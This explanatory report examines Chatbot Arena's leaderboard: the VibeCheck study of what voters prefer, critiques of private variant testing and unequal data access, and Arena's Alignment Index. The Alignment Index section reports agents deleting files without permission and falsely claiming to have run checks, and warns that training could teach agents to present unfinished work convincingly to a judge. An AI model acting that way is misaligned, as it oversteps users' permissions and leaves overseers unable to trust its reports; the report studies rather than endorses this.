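The same question came up with Llama 3, but counting headings could not answer it. Meta's model did about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on standard knowledge tests. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built a system to find out what voters liked about Llama 3. Gonzalez is the paper's last author, and he discussed "vibes-based" evaluation in his podcast interview that year.

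VibeCheck works in rounds:

1. **Propose traits.** GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and lists ways in which the answers differ. Each trait is a scale with two ends, such as formal to friendly. The system keeps the traits that come up most often.
2. **Score pairs.** Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, decide which answer in each pair is further along each scale. They see every pair in both orders, and a judge that changes its verdict counts as having seen no difference. The system drops traits on which the judges rarely agree or the two models barely differ.
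3. **Test the traits.** One simple statistical model uses the scores to predict which language model wrote which answer, and another uses them to predict the human vote. The researchers measure accuracy on battles held back for the test.
4. **Repeat.** GPT-4o looks at the pairs where the first prediction failed and proposes new traits.

The researchers compared the results with a ready-made list of ten traits that GPT-4o had written without seeing the answers:

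| Traits | Correct model | Correct vote, all prompts | Correct vote, science and coding | Correct vote, writing and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 60.6% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Ready-made list | 72.1% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 59.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, VibeCheck identified the model with 80% accuracy and predicted the vote with 61% accuracy. But in the detailed results, the ready-made list scored 61% on votes, and VibeCheck scored 59% after three rounds. VibeCheck was better than the list at telling the models apart, but it predicted votes better only for writing and chat. Extra rounds didn't improve vote prediction overall, which is unsurprising because each round looks for traits that identify the model.

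A coin toss would correctly predict 50% of votes between evenly matched models, so these traits explain only a little of how people vote. The rest could come from the substance of the answers, noise, or traits that the judges scored badly. Llama 3 also helped judge its own answers, and Dunlap and colleagues warn that judges may favour their own writing.

In another test, VibeCheck compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and found most of the differences that 200 annotators had reported. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts. A tool for describing style can easily overlook such errors. The researchers also say that a trait such as "engaging" may predict votes only because accurate answers seem more engaging.

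### Whether voters prefer less safe answers

In the abstract of her March 2026 talk *Evaluation beyond benchmarks*, Dunlap (2026) lists as one of her surprising findings that "Arena users tend to prefer less safe responses". The closest result in her dissertation is the narrower finding that voters tended to prefer answers "less focused on ethics".

That result comes from the same VibeCheck experiment, which used Arena battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. One trait ranged from giving factual information without comment on ethics to offering ethical considerations. The two judges agreed on it moderately well (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Llama's answers were closer to the factual end than its opponents' were, and in the regression that predicted votes, being closer to that end was associated with winning. Llama's answers also had more jokes,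 examples and bold text, which were each associated with winning too.

An answer can be safe without moral commentary. If someone asks how to get out of a lease, a paragraph on the ethics of keeping promises protects no one. The experiment covers only three models, but it is decent evidence that voters in 2024 disliked being lectured. It did not measure harm, so it does not show that they preferred harmful answers.

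Preferences also depended on the task. Among the ready-made traits, humour and emotional expression were associated with winning in writing and chat but with losing in science and coding, where logical rigour mattered most. A single overall ranking averages these preferences across tasks.

The dissertation's last study looks for changes in style without starting from votes. Dunlap uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which a person can label. She runs different models' answers through one "reader" model and compares how often each feature appears. Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, she found that answers increasingly discussed trade-offs and, from GPT-4.1 onwards, offered personalised follow-ups. The method needed between an eighth and a half as much text processing as asking a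 language model to compare the answers directly. The study doesn't establish why OpenAI's models changed, or whether Arena votes contributed.

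## How laboratories use the leaderboard, and what critics say

Laboratories use Arena before a launch to compare versions of a model, and at launch to advertise the one they release. They enter unreleased models under code names so that voters cannot tell who made them. According to Arena, "Nano-Banana" was the code name of an image model that Google released in August 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. By April 2025 the site had run more than 300 of these pre-release tests and ranked just over 400 public models.

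### The company and its customers

Arena had no revenue before it became a company in April 2025. It raised $100 million the next month at a valuation of $600 million, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile for investors. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. For their work, the users get free access to the models instead of pay.

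Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the December figure. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January, according to The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026), and at $3.1 billion in October. The University of California's investment office co-led the January round, so the university where the project began now owns part of the company.

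Arena therefore earns money from the developers it ranks. Sacra says Arena charges them by the number of battles, which gives it a reason to resist limits on testing. It also has a reason to be strict, since developers would soon stop paying to be measured by a ranking that nobody believed.

The most detailed case against the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), predates the paid service, so it cannot show whether the payments changed anything. It examines 2 million battles and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they started the study because one of their own models seemed to appear in too few battles.

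Between them, the critics argue that voters reward things other than quality, that a developer who tests many versions in private can release whichever one voters happen to like, and that the largest developers receive most of the data and can train on it. If they are right, a high rank may reflect how hard a company worked on Arena more than how useful its model is.

### Votes won by style

Meta gave critics their best example in April 2025. It announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

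Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers themselves, and changed its policy to make results fairer and easier to reproduce.

The experimental version still ranked fifth with style control applied, because style control at the time corrected for length and formatting but not emojis or tone. Some of the gap between fifth and 32nd may have been a real difference in quality, but a developer had clearly found something voters liked that Arena was not yet measuring.

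Staff at Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, far more than the 17% to 27% disagreement between experts and voters in Arena's own 2024 study. If every vote had a winner and Surge's staff always picked one too, random votes would have produced about 50% disagreement. Votes that bad could not have produced a leaderboard that reliably puts strong models above weak ones. Surge may have looked at closer contests, counted ties differently or applied a stricter standard. It also sells an alternative to Arena's volunteers, so the 52% is better read as a sign of different preferences among careful raters and casual voters than as an error rate.

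Arena has partly accepted the point. It says it launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference. Its rankings of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, also look quite different from its chat ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth in the main text ranking in November 2026 but led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in text but seventh in coding, so chat rank would have been a poor guide to choosing a coding agent.

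Researchers have also shown that people who can recognize a model's answers can raise its rank by repeatedly voting for it. This is a separate problem from developers tuning their models to please honest voters.

### The best of many private variants

Singh and colleagues say Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few favored developers test many versions of a model at once and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4.

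LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes this. The company says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Some of those nine were presumably the variants that Cohere's researchers submitted for the study. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests the published policy had not been clear.

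Whether private testing distorts the ranking depends on whether the top-scoring variant is better at winning votes or was just lucky.

Luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer submits 50 identical copies of one model. Each copy's score differs from the true one by chance, with a standard error of 5 points, which corresponds to a margin of about ±10. The highest of 50 such scores will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or 11 points. LMArena's own estimate is also about 11 points, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With fewer copies, the expected gain shrinks slowly:

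| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

The excess fades once people vote on the released model, because the earlier luck doesn't affect the new votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point excess from 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes, and to about 1 point after 27,000. The gap between first and second place in November 2026 was 7 points. LMArena is right that the effect disappears, but it can last through the launch, when a company most wants a good rank.

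Scores are noisier when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model more than once, and two of its scores were 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the margins were ±27 and about ±20, so the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. That is correct, but a developer allowed to choose between them could still gain 15 points without improving the model. With margins of ±27, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 28 points too high on average.

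The paper's simulation produced much larger gains, of more than 100 points by LMArena's account. LMArena objected that the researchers had drawn the scores from a bell curve centered on 1,200 and had chosen its width themselves. For the best of 50 variants to score 100 points above the average, the standard deviation would have to be about 44 points, roughly nine times the voting noise in the example above. Luck cannot explain a spread that wide after thousands of votes, so the variants themselves would have to differ.

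If private testing finds a version that voters really do prefer, the gain in score does not fade as more votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But voters also preferred the experimental Maverick, and more votes would have confirmed its high score without making it any better at other work. Private testing therefore matters more because it gives developers an easy way to learn what voters like than because it produces lucky scores. The harm depends on how far voters' preferences differ from what makes a model useful.

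### Unequal access to the data

When a developer runs its own model for Arena, it receives the prompts that visitors send to that model. More battles therefore mean more data. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share from the battles its models had played:

| Developer or group | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two | 61.4% |
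| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena complained that the study put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the dispute is about definitions. The study separates open-weight models, which are free to download, from fully open-source ones, which come with more of the material used to make them. The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

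One of the two causes of the inequality is that Arena shows some models much more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors want to use them. That is reasonable for a popular website, but the 2024 Arena paper described a different rule, which favored the pairs of models whose results were most uncertain.

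Arena also retires models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had stopped appearing without announcement, though Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 names. Of those 205, 64% were open. Retirement can also make the scores less reliable. The Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare two language models that never faced each other, so if the old battles involved different kinds of questions from the new ones, the comparison mixes results from both kinds.

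It is harder to establish whether the data helps a developer climb the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard differs from Arena because its prompts are fixed and people do not vote on the answers.

This is true, but awkward for LMArena. Its researchers had promoted Arena-Hard as a close substitute for human votes, citing the high correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation is that high, a doubled win rate on Arena-Hard should suggest some improvement on Arena too.

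LMArena has a good defence. The correlation came from existing models, most of which had not been trained for the test, and training on a test's source material can break that correlation. Arena-Hard's prompts came from Arena, so the experiment was close to practising on past papers. On Arena's scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 200 points, nearly the gap between the leader in November 2026 and a small IBM model. The whole gain seems unlikely to carry over to live voting.

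Arena has since published better evidence than its critics had that training on its votes helps a model on its leaderboard, though only for image models. In October 2026 its researchers trained image models on 5 million Arena votes and on scores for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The result doesn't show whether the votes or the criteria caused the rise, and the pictures may simply have improved. But a company that can train on Arena votes has an obvious advantage on Arena, and the remaining dispute is about how large it is.

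### What Arena agreed to change

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and LMArena's response accepted only one of them more or less as written:

| Recommendation | LMArena's position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Publish results only for publicly available models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Allow any number, if the site has room |
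| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No commitment |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, as the 2024 paper proposed | Keep showing the best models more often |
| List every retired model | Mark retired models clearly |

LMArena added its own rule that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The threshold is generous. A developer testing ten identical copies already gets most of the benefit of testing 50, so a limit of three would do more to reduce the advantage.

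By late 2026 Arena did not seem to have gone much further. In its news summaries up to October, it announced neither a limit on private variants nor a rule making every score public, so those two recommendations probably remain unadopted. Two of the top 15 models in the November coding ranking are labeled "Preliminary", which may stem from the 2025 promise or may only mean that the models are new.

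### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which ranks models by how well agents act in line with what their users intended, rather than by which answers people like. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Arena found failures in leading models, including deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that they had not run.

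Arena lists the index among its agent rankings, which do not use battles. In those rankings, as Arena explains in its methodology, the site assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The original version used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints;
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it;
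- how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error;
- whether it tried to use a tool that does not exist.

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models. If 62% of tasks succeed with one model and the average is 55%, that model's effect is plus 7 percentage points. Arena assigns models to tasks at random, so a model cannot come out ahead just because it attracts easier tasks. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and averages the signals into an overall score.

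The Alignment Index presumably makes a similar comparison, but someone has to recognize a failure first. A deleted file leaves a trace in the session's log, while catching a false claim about a check requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it did. Nobody is likely to read 90,000 logs by hand, so a language model probably does much of this checking. That calls for caution, because Arena's own research, published a week before the index, found that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

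The index addresses the objection about style best. A friendly tone does not bring back a deleted file, though it could still affect any signal that relies on the user's praise or approval. Private variants remain a problem, because a developer can test many of them and pick the luckiest result on any noisy measure. Each model has about 3,300 sessions on average. If a model fails seriously in 1% of them, the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point, so the index could not reliably distinguish it from a model that fails in 1.3%.

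The objection to training on the data is less clear-cut here than it is for chat votes. Training an agent on these sessions may teach it to stop deleting files, which users want. It could also teach the agent to describe its unfinished work more convincingly, and a judge that reads only the agent's account would then give it a better score.

The index does not reduce Arena's conflict of interest. Arena announced the index on the same day as its $200 million funding round, and the companies whose agents Arena grades are also likely customers for its paid evaluations.
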